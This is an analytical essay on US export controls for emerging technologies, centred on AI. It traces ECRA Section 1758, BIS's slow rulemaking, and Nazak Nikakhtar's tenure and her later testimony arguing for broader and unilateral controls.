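# Nazak Nikakhtar on export controls for emerging and foundational technologies

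## The 2018 law, the notice that listed AI, and Nikakhtar's role

Nazak Nikakhtar is an American trade lawyer and economist who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for about six months in 2019. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. These controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which told the government to find and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November BIS included artificial intelligence in a public list of candidates for control. Few controls followed, and Nikakhtar later criticised the bureau for doing so little.

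### How a US export control works

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. The exporter then checks whether that reason applies to the destination. Many listed items can go to close allies without a licence but need one for China. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

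Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on its recipient or purpose. Exports to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence, often even for EAR99 items. BIS can also refuse a licence for an unlisted product bound for a military use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal, ultimately to the President.

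Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as hardware. A company or university that releases controlled know-how to a foreign national in the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Published information and the results of fundamental research fall outside the EAR. Both rules matter for AI because the field recruits internationally and publishes much of its work.

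*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, reports that goods on the Commerce Control List made up 13.7% of US exports by value in 2019, but only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, needed a licence. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible items that year, approving about 85% and denying just over 1%. The denial rate was low partly because exporters don't submit applications they know would fail. Much therefore depends on what BIS puts on the list.

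Most entries on the list come from agreements with other supplier countries. The four main supplier groups include the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body of 42 members with the broadest coverage of civilian technology. Governments prefer multilateral controls because unilateral ones can fail. If a buyer can get enough of a comparable item from a non-US source (the regulations call this foreign availability), a unilateral American control doesn't stop the buyer and costs American firms the sale. But agreement among dozens of countries takes time, and a new technology can spread before any of these groups has considered it.

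### Why Congress paired the law with one on foreign investment

ECRA gave the system a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had last expired in 2001, and presidents had since kept the controls in force under emergency powers. ECRA became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, together with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. That act strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks.

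Members of Congress worried that Chinese companies could acquire American technology by buying into an American company, which CFIUS could examine. They also worried that a Chinese firm could form a joint venture abroad and receive the know-how there, with no American business changing hands. Thomas Feddo, the Treasury official nominated in 2019 to oversee investment reviews, told senators at his confirmation hearing that joint ventures that do not contribute a US business are "more appropriately tackled through the export controls process" (Senate Banking Committee, *Nominations of Thomas Peter Feddo, Nazak Nikakhtar, Ian Paul Steff, Michelle Bowman*, 2019). Congress wrote the same idea into ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code, which calls for regulating the release of such technologies "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction."

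AI was part of the discussion from the start. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in April 2018, its chairman, Edward Royce, argued that it would close gaps through which technology "like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" could reach Beijing.

### Section 1758, step by step

The mandate is in Section 1758 of ECRA, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Congress told the President to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" in coordination with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) says the work would fall to BIS in practice. The agencies are to look for technologies that are essential to national security and not already among specified "critical technologies" in the foreign investment statute, which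 directs the search to technologies that older lists miss.

The agencies must draw evidence from public information, classified intelligence, CFIUS reviews of deals, and advice from Commerce's advisory committees. Congress assigned one of these committees, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, to identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years.

The agencies must then take three things into account:

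- how far foreign countries are developing the technology
- what a control might do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

Congress did not say how to weigh these factors, and they provide at least as many reasons against imposing a control as for it. A US control may achieve little if foreign laboratories already have the technology. If American firms lead because they sell worldwide, a control may damage the lead it was meant to protect. An official or company that opposed a particular control could usually find an argument in one of the three factors.

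The process must also include a period for public comment. Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls." The Secretary can decide how strict they are but must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so identifying a technology normally leads to a licence requirement for China. Congress allowed exceptions, including for the sale of finished products that a company generally offers to its customers and for contributions to industry standards. The Secretary can also act quickly through interim controls, such as by telling a particular company that it needs a licence.

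The United States can impose a control before other countries agree to it. The Secretary of State must propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not listed it within three years, the responsible agency decides whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control. Commerce must report on this process to Congress and to CFIUS at least every 180 days.

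Section 1758 does not define "emerging" or "foundational", so the agencies had to decide what the terms covered before they could identify any technologies. It sets deadlines for reports but none for identifying technologies or imposing controls. By contrast, the next section of the Act, on licence requirements for countries under arms embargo, gave Commerce 270 days to carry out the results of a review.

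### The notice of 19 November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by considering how to define emerging technologies. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for public comment before an agency drafts a rule. BIS explained that some technologies were missing from the Commerce Control List because they were so new that no one had evaluated their effect on national security. It was interested in technologies that could be used in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or that could give the United States a military or intelligence advantage.

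BIS listed fourteen "representative" categories: AI and machine learning; biotechnology; position, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing (3D printing); robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance. The AI category had eleven items.

| Item under "AI and machine learning" | Examples BIS gave |
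|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | Brain modelling, time series prediction, classification |
| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic algorithms, genetic programming |
| Reinforcement learning | None |
| Computer vision | Object recognition, image understanding |
| Expert systems | Decision support systems, teaching systems |
| Speech and audio processing | Speech recognition and production |
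| Natural language processing | Machine translation |
| Planning | Scheduling, game playing |
| Audio and video manipulation | Voice cloning, deepfakes |
| AI cloud technologies | None |
| AI chipsets | None |

This list covers nearly the whole field of AI as it stood in 2018. Nearly all the items are research areas or general methods, whereas an entry on the Commerce Control List describes a product or a body of know-how by its technical properties. The AI category did not make clear whether BIS had in mind a targeting system, a translation app or both. The eleven items were only examples, since BIS introduced them with "such as". Related technology, including swarming robots, automated analysis algorithms and faceprint recognition, also appeared under other headings.

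The list drew on more than one source. CM Trade Law's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) noted that it largely matched the technologies in a 2018 report on China by DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with technology companies. Nikakhtar later told senators that BIS had drawn up the list with technical advice from other agencies, whose experts had judged which categories were most critical to national security.

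BIS asked the public how to define emerging technology, what criteria would identify the important technologies within each category, and what sources could help identify them. It also asked which other categories deserved review, how far development had progressed in the United States and abroad, and how controls would affect American leadership. The last of its seven questions was whether there were other approaches, such as judging a technology by its maturity.

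The notice did not change exporters' obligations. It set no performance thresholds, added no classification numbers and imposed no licence requirements. Technologies in the fourteen categories remained controlled only for embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism, and certain restricted uses and users. BIS said it did not seek to extend its reach to fundamental research or change existing entries on the Commerce Control List, and it left foundational technologies for a separate notice. It expected the process to lead to proposed rules and said it aimed to identify "specific emerging technologies" within the broad categories.

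### What the public comments objected to

The comment period was to end on 19 December 2018. After requests for more time, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2019.

Industry groups urged BIS to draw any controls narrowly, according to Fergusson and colleagues. Nikakhtar gave a fuller summary in written answers to senators that June. She reported that commenters generally supported action against threats from emerging technologies, but also wanted BIS to weigh innovation, U.S. competitiveness, foreign investment in the United States, and the chances of getting other governments to adopt the same controls. Nikakhtar was the official responsible for the policy at the time, and her summary covers all fourteen categories together.

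These concerns apply to the AI entry because it is so broad. A licence requirement for all "computer vision" technology would cover factory inspection and medical imaging as well as military surveillance. Under the deemed export rule, it could also require American laboratories to get licences before sharing unpublished work with some of their own foreign staff. Since researchers in many countries use the same published methods, a unilateral control on a general technique would also face the problem of foreign availability.

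Still, BIS had not proposed to control computer vision as a whole. It wanted help finding specific technologies, which gave it some reason to ask broadly at first. The comments were a strong argument against turning the AI category into a rule as it stood, but a much weaker one against controlling particular AI products or capabilities within it.

### Nikakhtar's part

Matthew Borman, BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, signed the notice on 14 November 2018. Nikakhtar was then Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis, a post to which the Senate had confirmed her that March. The post is in the International Trade Administration, a part of Commerce separate from BIS, whose work includes promoting exports. The Reagan administration had moved export licensing out of that agency in 1985 to keep it separate from export promotion. Neither the notice nor the hearing record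 shows that Nikakhtar helped write the list.

She took on the duties of Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS, early in 2019. She testified on 5 June that she had spent three and a half months at the bureau, which implies a start around 20 February. *Trump nominates BIS undersecretary*, a trade press report by Gillis, puts the start in early March. The comment period had closed by either date, so she inherited the comments and the job of turning them into rules. President Trump nominated her to the post itself in April.

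Nikakhtar had begun her career at BIS in 2002 as an industry analyst, then worked at the International Trade Administration before practising as a trade and export control lawyer. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, acknowledged her "extensive experience in international trade" but thought her experience in national security and export controls "more limited". Describing her own experience, she stressed that she had conducted internal investigations for clients whose compliance agreements with the government addressed national security concerns.

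"Time is of the essence," she told the committee. She testified that she had been leading the department's work to bring its regulations into line with ECRA, that BIS was consulting industry to identify emerging technologies, and that she had begun an initiative with allied governments to coordinate controls and widen checks on how buyers use what they receive. The senators, who had six nominees to question in about an hour and a half, asked Nikakhtar in person about car tariffs, 3D-printed guns and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, but not about this work.

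She discusses emerging technologies at more length in her written answers, but mentions AI only as one of the fourteen categories. Senator Jerry Moran asked how she would avoid harming American innovators. She replied that companies fund the next generation of technology with revenue from global markets and "cannot afford to take any step backwards." She proposed identifying the dual-use technologies that pose significant risks, controlling them multilaterally "to the maximum extent possible," and sharing information with allies so that buyers could not evade the controls.

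In her answers to Senator Mark Warner, Nikakhtar wrote that the fourteen categories did not cover everything that might need control, and that further technologies on the priority list of Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan, might also warrant evaluation. She described China's strategy of civil-military integration as one that draws "virtually the entire civilian sector" into the defence market, and wrote that this now informed how BIS analysed commercial technology. She also warned about defining controls too narrowly, because adversaries had been passing over controlled high-end items and buying simpler, uncontrolled ones from which they could build a functional equivalent. She wrote that controls needed to be flexible enough to prevent this but specific enough for companies to follow.

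These positions are compatible but in tension. If China can turn more commercial technology to military use, more of it is worth controlling, which makes it harder to win allied agreement on each control or to spare American firms the cost. Nikakhtar did not explain in 2019 which consideration should take priority, and she did not apply either to AI. She promised a notice on foundational technologies "in a few weeks"; BIS published it in August 2020.

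She had left the bureau long before then. On 29 August 2019 she gave up the acting duties and returned to Industry and Analysis, according to Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019). Neither she nor the department gave a reason, and her nomination formally remained in place. It had been in trouble since June, when two senators said they could not advance it until they had seen an unpublished report on car imports that she had contributed to. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that divisions inside BIS might have hampered her as she tried to define policies. Reuters also heard that her emphasis on national security often put her at odds with industry, though another source said she was very open to meeting companies. Many of those companies were still waiting for BIS to propose rules specifying which technologies it meant to control.

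## The slow rulemaking and her 2022 case for a broad definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a control on AI software on 6 January 2020, four months after Nikakhtar gave up the acting post. It covered programs that train deep convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images, to find objects in satellite pictures and other mapping data. Exporters needed a licence to send this software anywhere except Canada.

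### A narrow rule on AI software

The control applied only to software that met four conditions at once, which BIS set out in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The software had to:

1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
2. standardise those examples by scale, colour and rotation
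3. train the network to detect the object from them
4. use the trained network to find the object by matching its rotational pattern

The rule did not cover a program that did all of this without a graphical interface, or one that trained its network without first standardising rotation.

BIS put the software in a temporary class for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. An item in this class becomes EAR99 after a year unless BIS extends the control or moves the item to a permanent entry. The government planned to propose the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement in the meantime. BIS renewed the control in January 2021.

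SPIE, a professional society for optics, thought the rule's likely target was military intelligence from satellites. Its *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* still advised companies making similar software for self-driving cars to check whether the rule covered them. Lawyers disagreed about whether BIS was carrying out Section 1758. White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control* implied in its title that it was, while Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) found no direct tie to the emerging-technology work. BIS had cited ECRA as its legal authority without mentioning Section 1758.

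### Thirty-seven emerging technologies and no foundational ones

BIS later counted the software as an emerging technology. Jeremy Pelter, its acting head, gave the bureau's total on 8 September 2021 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security effects of trade with China. According to the commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021), BIS had identified 37 emerging technologies and controlled them through four final rules.

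| Date | Step by BIS |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | First of the four final rules, while Nikakhtar led the bureau |
| 6 January 2020 | Second final rule: geospatial imagery software |
| 17 June 2020 | Third final rule: items related to chemical and biological weapons |
| 27 August 2020 | Advance notice on foundational technologies |
| 5 October 2020 | Fourth final rule |
| November 2020 | Proposed control on gene-editing software |
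| 23 May 2022 | End of the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies |

Multilateral groups had also adopted 36 of the 37 controls. Pelter did not name the exception, but it was almost certainly the geospatial software, which BIS had controlled unilaterally. He also said that BIS had worked on emerging technologies through these groups before ECRA. Many of the 36 might therefore have reached the Commerce Control List without Section 1758, so the total is weak evidence of what the law had added.

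Most of the controls also had little to do with AI. Emma Rafaelof, an analyst on the commission's staff, counted 24 items in the June 2020 rule alone. She observed in *Unfinished Business* (2021) that these items did not appear to relate directly to any of the fourteen categories in the 2018 notice. They came out of continuing multilateral talks on chemical and biological weapons.

Outsiders had trouble telling which rules BIS had issued under the mandate. In August 2020, lawyers at Wiley, where Nikakhtar was a partner by 2022, wrote in *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foundational Technologies, Potential Export Controls and CFIUS Impacts* that BIS had not yet issued a rule on emerging technologies. By BIS's later count, it had already issued three.

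BIS had only asked for advice on foundational technologies. In *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), it asked how to define the term and which existing items deserved stricter treatment. BIS suggested looking at items that already needed a licence for military users in China, Russia or Venezuela, including chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems. It also proposed looking for technologies that foreign buyers had tried to obtain illegally, since such attempts could indicate a dependence on American supply. A year later Pelter said BIS had reviewed about 80 comments and was preparing proposals for the multilateral groups. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Can Look to Speed Up Emerging, Foundational Tech Effort* reported from the hearing that BIS had not controlled any foundational technologies.

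### BIS's defence and the commission's criticism

Pelter defended the slow pace to the commission mainly by pointing to foreign availability. He argued that a unilateral control on a widely available item would not keep it from China, and that over time the lost sales would deprive American companies of the revenue that pays for their research.

His evidence came from the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial spacecraft as munitions, while other countries continued to license them under their more lenient dual-use rules. BIS studies found that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Companies that answered a later survey estimated their lost sales between 2009 and 2012 at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion.

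These figures support the claim that strict unilateral rules can reduce sales, though other causes may have contributed to the fall in market share. They do not show whether China obtained the same technology elsewhere. The satellite rules were also unusually broad. They required a licence for every country and applied to any foreign-made satellite with a controlled American part, so customers in allied countries avoided American suppliers. A control that applied only to China would give those customers much less reason to avoid American suppliers, although manufacturers that also sold to China might still design their satellites without American parts.

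Pelter gave other reasons for the delay. The agencies that fund new research often have little to do with export controls, so BIS had to bring them in. It is also hard to say which technology is essential to national security when no one knows where the research will lead. The pandemic led the Wassenaar Arrangement to cancel its activities in 2020, temporarily closing BIS's preferred route. Meanwhile, Pelter said, BIS had tightened licence rules for Chinese military users and had about 420 Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

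The commission's staff had already rejected much of this. Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities." Congress had told an advisory committee to look five to ten years ahead, but the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, and Rafaelof found no sign that its discussions had led to any action.

At the hearing, Derek Scissors, a commissioner and economist at the American Enterprise Institute, objected to Pelter's statement that BIS would follow "the normal course" in identifying technologies. He said Congress had passed ECRA because it thought the normal course inadequate. "It's been three years, and we've done almost nothing," he said, and asked how Congress should measure progress. Pelter answered that no specific number of controls would be right. Another commissioner, Michael Wessel, called the multilateral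 strategy "exceptionally slow." Pelter offered to look for ways to speed up but would not give up the preference for multilateral controls.

That November the commission recommended that Congress create a review group, chaired by the Defense Secretary, to identify critical technologies and direct Commerce to control them, as The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported. Commerce would still have written the rules for those technologies.

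Section 1758 allows agencies to decide that a control would not work, so a low count does not prove that BIS neglected its duty. But Pelter reported no such decision for any of the fourteen categories, so Congress could not tell whether BIS had rejected a control on AI chips or speech recognition or had not finished considering one.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 11 May 2022, titled *Threats to U.S. National Security*, Nikakhtar argued that foreign buyers can most easily acquire a technology while it is new. At that stage no one can list all its uses, so a government that waits until it understands them may act after the technology has spread. She called AI "a perfect example" because the same advances could serve both commerce and dangerous purposes, some of them still unknown.

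Pelter had also started from uncertainty about where research would lead, but he saw it as a reason to study a technology longer before controlling it. Their disagreement is about whether it is worse to control a harmless technology for some years or to miss a dangerous one.

Nikakhtar granted that narrow and broad definitions both have drawbacks. A narrow definition takes longer to prepare, and officials who try to describe a technology they don't yet understand may leave out something important. Developers can also make small changes to "design out" of the control. The geospatial rule, for example, covers only programs with all four of its listed features, so removing any one would take a program outside it. A broad definition is quicker to adopt but, she acknowledged, risks regulating more exports than national security requires.

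As a remedy, she wrote that BIS could, under either definition, require licences only for the countries and organisations that pose the greatest risks and exempt allies. In a passage on foreign investment, she called a broader definition applied to a narrow set of countries "the most effective and efficient national security approach." BIS had instead defined the geospatial software narrowly and controlled it for every destination except Canada.

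Limiting the controls to certain countries would spare most trade with allies, and it fits the law, which requires, at a minimum, licences for exports to embargoed countries. It would not make a broad category any clearer to companies that sell to China or to laboratories with Chinese staff, and BIS would have to stop exempt buyers from passing the technology on.

Nikakhtar asked BIS to narrow the exemption for fundamental research, which would have added to the burden on universities. AI was first on her list of fields where she thought the exemption let advanced know-how reach adversaries. She argued for a broad definition but did not propose wording for AI or estimate how many licences the definition would require. Her remedy reduces one burden of a broad definition, but she gave no basis for judging how large the remaining burden would be.

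Twelve days after her testimony, BIS settled a separate question, whether to distinguish "emerging" from "foundational" technologies. In *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on marine toxins, it announced that it would stop using either label and would call them all "Section 1758 technologies". BIS wrote that choosing between the labels had sometimes delayed controls and that the law did not require it to choose. The four toxins in the proposal were difficult to label because they occur in nature and so are hardly new, but new methods had made them easier to produce and purify.

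This removed one cause of delay, but BIS did not adopt broader definitions. It proposed to control four named toxins, unilaterally unless other governments agreed to match the controls. BIS began controlling the toxins in January 2023, under a rule that also implemented decisions by the Australia Group, the multilateral body for chemical and biological weapons (Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023)).

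### How the delay affected investment reviews

The slow rulemaking also limited the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Parties to certain deals must notify CFIUS if the American business works with "critical technologies", which include any technology identified under Section 1758. If BIS has not identified a technology and no older list covers it, the technology does not trigger this requirement.

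CFIUS can still investigate a deal that no one has reported. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not controlled the suits as an emerging technology. But the committee has to find such deals itself. Rafaelof cited research showing that American AI start-ups received just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and argued that a clear definition of AI would probably have made filing mandatory for some of those deals. She did not estimate how many, or identify a harmful deal that CFIUS had missed.

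Business groups also had a stake in the list. They supported the 2018 investment law partly because Congress paired it with ECRA, as Hanke (2021) recalled in testimony to the commission. Nikakhtar wrote that CFIUS's new authority had "languished" for nearly four years. She again recommended a broad definition, with mandatory filing only for investors from the countries of greatest concern, to avoid deterring other investors.

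She also told the hearing that her team had been "completely in the dark" when she was Commerce's lead representative on CFIUS, according to The Washington Times (2022). She had often worked until three in the morning, searching public sources for a buyer's ultimate owner. A list of technologies would have brought more deals to the committee but would not have supplied the missing intelligence about ownership.

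### Acting before allies

Pelter explained that BIS wrote its controls with specific technical parameters partly so that other governments could adopt them. Getting a group of 42 countries to agree to control a whole field such as machine learning would be much harder, so the broad definition Nikakhtar preferred depended on the United States being willing to act alone.

Nikakhtar argued that the United States should act first, "with faith that our allies will likely follow our lead." Europe has closer economic ties to China than the United States does, she wrote, and Japan and South Korea are more exposed geographically. In her view, waiting until they can all move at the same speed delays controls that the United States needs for its own security.

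Nikakhtar used Huawei as her example. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, while she led the bureau, and adopted a presumption of denial for licence applications. American businesses warned that foreign competitors would take over their sales. Nikakhtar wrote that allied countries instead quietly reduced their own sales, though no law required them to, and that this led to the "crushing defeat" of Huawei's smartphone business.

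The timing makes this hard to accept as a full explanation. In May and August 2020 BIS extended its licence requirement to foreign-made chips for Huawei if their makers used certain American technology, so many foreign chipmakers then legally needed American permission. Nikakhtar did not discuss these rules in her account, and her evidence of Huawei's defeat was an August 2021 press report on its falling revenue, published a year after the second rule. She did not name a country or company that had withdrawn before the rules. Some may well have done so, and she was in a position to hear of it, but the fall in revenue does not show how much of the withdrawal was voluntary.

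The Huawei case better supports a more limited conclusion, that the United States can act alone effectively when foreign producers depend on American tools. It may not have that leverage over AI methods that researchers everywhere can read about and reproduce. The Huawei control also applied to one company. Nikakhtar warned in a footnote that listing a company is no substitute for controlling a technology, so allies' response to the Huawei control is limited evidence of how they would respond to controls on a technology.

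Allies may also lack the legal means to follow. Wolf (2021) told the commission that, with rare exceptions, only the United States has broad legal authority to use export controls for purposes beyond traditional non-proliferation. This strengthens her argument against waiting, since agreement could take years, but makes her confidence that others will catch up less justified. The United States restricted advanced chips for China on its own in October 2022, but it still needed matching commitments from other countries because the supply chain crossed so many borders, as the Center for a New American Security argued (CNAS (2023)).

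Nikakhtar had put more emphasis on multilateral controls in her June 2019 answers to senators, though she left room for unilateral action, and BIS had listed Huawei only weeks before. Her view of revenue had changed more. She had once stressed that global sales pay for new technology, but she now rejected the "prevailing notion" that companies need sales to China to fund it, and argued that they could sell more at home and to allies instead. She gave no figures to show that those markets could replace the lost sales.

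### When a foreign substitute is good enough

In 2023 Nikakhtar answered the argument from foreign availability more directly, telling a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that BIS tends not to control a technology that is available abroad, or else approves licences to export it. She argued that a foreign company may not be willing to sell its product to China. The foreign product may also be worse, in which case an American control still forces the buyer to accept lower performance.

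Both points are sound, and the regulations already allow for them, because a foreign item counts only if it is of comparable quality and China can get enough of it. Her complaint was therefore about how BIS applied the test. She asked BIS to publish its product comparisons every quarter, with confidential business details removed. Without those comparisons, outsiders cannot judge whether BIS has been too quick to conclude that a substitute exists.

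Neither point helps where China can make the item itself. Pelter had told the commission that China was a "near-peer competitor" in many emerging fields. Nikakhtar went further in 2022, describing China as "vastly ahead" of the United States in AI without citing a source. If she was right, a broad American control on AI would have denied China less than she suggested. She blamed China's progress partly on transfers of American data and technology. That is a reason to restrict whatever China still needs from the United States, but doing so requires identifying those items rather than controlling the whole field.

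### Her own months in charge

The nearly four years of delay that Nikakhtar criticized include the roughly six months when she ran BIS. One of the four rules dates from that period. If the geospatial software was the only unilateral control, every control in that rule had multilateral backing, so the rule did not follow the approach she later recommended. She had promised a notice on foundational technologies within weeks, but it did not appear until a year after she left the post.

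She bears only part of the responsibility for the delay, because she took over after the comment period had closed, several departments had to agree, and most of it came after August 2019. But in 2022 she wrote about what "the U.S. Government" had failed to do and did not explain what had prevented her from moving faster.

The same applies to the figure she gave at the Senate hearing, that in 2018–19 the government had granted or taken no action on 99% of export licences, so that "almost all are allowed" (Coalition for Prosperous America's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on China*). The figure is consistent with the 2019 denial rate of just over 1%. But an exporter does not receive a licence when BIS takes no action on an application, so her conclusion overstated how much BIS allowed. She was in charge of those decisions for about half of 2019.

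## Her 2023 case for controlling technologies left off the list

On 11 May 2023, a year after her Senate testimony, Nikakhtar told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that BIS had identified only "roughly 50 or so" emerging and foundational technologies (Nikakhtar, 2023, *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar*). Any others were EAR99, the default class for unlisted items, which BIS describes as mostly low-technology consumer goods. She called it "absurd" that some of the country's most dangerous technologies were subject to the same licensing rules as "tables and chairs."

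She was right about the default, but the count of 50 is weak evidence of neglect because she did not estimate how many technologies belonged on the list. She also assumed that some unlisted technologies were very dangerous, when the Section 1758 process is supposed to determine whether they are.

Some evidence supports her assumption. In January 2024 Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a review of BIS that drew on her testimony. They pointed out that the graphics processors used for AI could be exported to China without a licence before October 2022. Lam Research, which makes advanced chipmaking machines, had told investors in 2020 that it needed no licences to sell there. BIS restricted some AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, so their earlier absence from the controls did not mean they were harmless.

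### Sending an unlisted AI method to a Chinese company

Suppose an American company develops a new way to train AI models to coordinate groups of robots. The method could be useful in warehouses and in military drones. The company has kept it secret, and no entry on the Commerce Control List covers it.

Under the rules of May 2023, the company could send the method to an ordinary Chinese firm without a licence. It would need one if it knew the buyer would use the method in certain weapons of mass destruction programmes or for military intelligence. Kendler (2023), the BIS official in charge of licensing, described this requirement to the subcommittee that December in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*.

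A sale to the regular Chinese army might not have needed a licence. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee staff, BIS's rule on military users in China left out EAR99 items, while its rule for Russia covered everything under the EAR. BIS could still have imposed a licence requirement by writing to the company. Without such a letter, the company could have sent the method to a Chinese army unit on the same terms as an office chair, so the comparison with furniture holds.

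Nikakhtar wanted BIS to list more technologies, though not to require licences for all EAR99 items, and to review applications to send sensitive ones to China under a presumption of denial. She conceded that this was "very drastic" but argued that Chinese law can compel companies to divert what they buy, and that American officials cannot properly check whether they do. From 2016 to 2021 US officials averaged 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licences were active. Nikakhtar wanted BIS to license no sensitive items for China until Beijing allowed full inspections. Inspectors can count machines, but even full inspections might not help with the robot method because inspectors can't easily tell whether someone has copied a file.

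If the buyer were on the Entity List, the company would need a licence even though the method was EAR99. Its chances of getting one would depend on the review policy for that buyer. Many buyers faced a presumption of denial, but BIS reviewed some applications for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC case by case. AVIC, a state-owned aerospace and defence group, had a presumption of approval.

Nikakhtar wanted a presumption of denial for every company on the Entity List. She said at the hearing that case-by-case review "essentially removes them from the Entity List," as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). That is an exaggeration for unlisted technology, because if the buyer were not on the Entity List, the company could send it the robot method without any government review.

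Her point about corporate groups was better. SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells AI surveillance equipment, told investors that its listing by BIS had not materially harmed its business. Its lawyer had concluded that the restrictions applied only to the Beijing unit. Nikakhtar wanted BIS to list more affiliates, counting 5% ownership as affiliation, and to make exporters look for less obvious ties themselves.

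### Sharing the method in university research

If a university laboratory develops the method and intends to publish it, the laboratory can share its work with a Chinese doctoral student without a licence because the EAR excludes fundamental research that researchers are free to publish. The method is also unlisted, so the laboratory would normally need no licence even if it planned to keep the work secret.

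Nikakhtar would end the exclusion for countries of concern when research "pertains to or draws upon" technologies on the Commerce Control List. This would affect the robot method only if BIS listed it or the research drew on another listed technology. On a broad reading, "draws upon" might include any AI project that uses controlled chips. In 2022 she had also proposed immediately notifying universities that they needed licences to share controlled technology with any "non-U.S. persons," which would include citizens of allied countries.

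She argued that a technology should not be left uncontrolled just because research on it may be published later, and that Beijing can pressure students to bring knowledge home. A student in the laboratory does learn the method before the paper's readers do, and also learns which attempts failed. But if the laboratory publishes as planned, a licence requirement protects only that head start and the unpublished details.

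The American policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted dates from a 1985 Reagan administration directive. A National Academy of Sciences study found in 1982 that such research was only a "minor contributor" to the transfer of technology to the Soviet Union. The House staff considered the directive outdated and cited a National Science Foundation grant that had indirectly funded research involving a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. The grant recipient had argued that the list did not apply to fundamental research. The case is evidence of a gap in the rules, but the staff did not identify any technology that China gained from it.

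If the gap were closed, American laboratories could lose some of their foreign researchers. BIS took about 90 days on average to process a China application in 2022, according to Kendler, which is a long time for a student to wait to join a project. Under a presumption of denial, BIS would probably deny the student's application, whereas in 2020 it denied fewer than 1% of applications for deemed exports to Chinese nationals.

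Nikakhtar also wanted BIS to adopt the rule used for arms exports, which considers every citizenship a person has held. A Canadian researcher who was once a Chinese citizen could then need a licence, though US permanent residents would not. The rule might lead some researchers to take their skills to laboratories abroad, including in China. She did not estimate this loss, so she gave Congress no way to compare it with the know-how her proposal would protect.

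### Publishing the method, and controlling the data

The company or laboratory could also put the method online. Published technology is outside the EAR even if it is on the Commerce Control List, so no one would need a licence to send it to China. Nikakhtar warned that companies could publish a controlled technology, perhaps only briefly, to escape the rules. She named no company that had done so, and a company with a valuable secret would usually have a strong reason to keep it from competitors.

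She proposed requiring a licence to publish technologies that pose "the highest national security risks." She did not say who would choose these technologies or whether they could include unlisted ones, so it is unclear whether the robot method would need a licence.

The proposal would also raise a constitutional problem, which Nikakhtar did not address. Because the First Amendment protects speech, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require government permission before publication. In 2022 she had suggested sparing allies from broad controls, but a licence to publish cannot do that. An online paper is available to everyone at once, so researchers in allied countries would lose access along with those in China.

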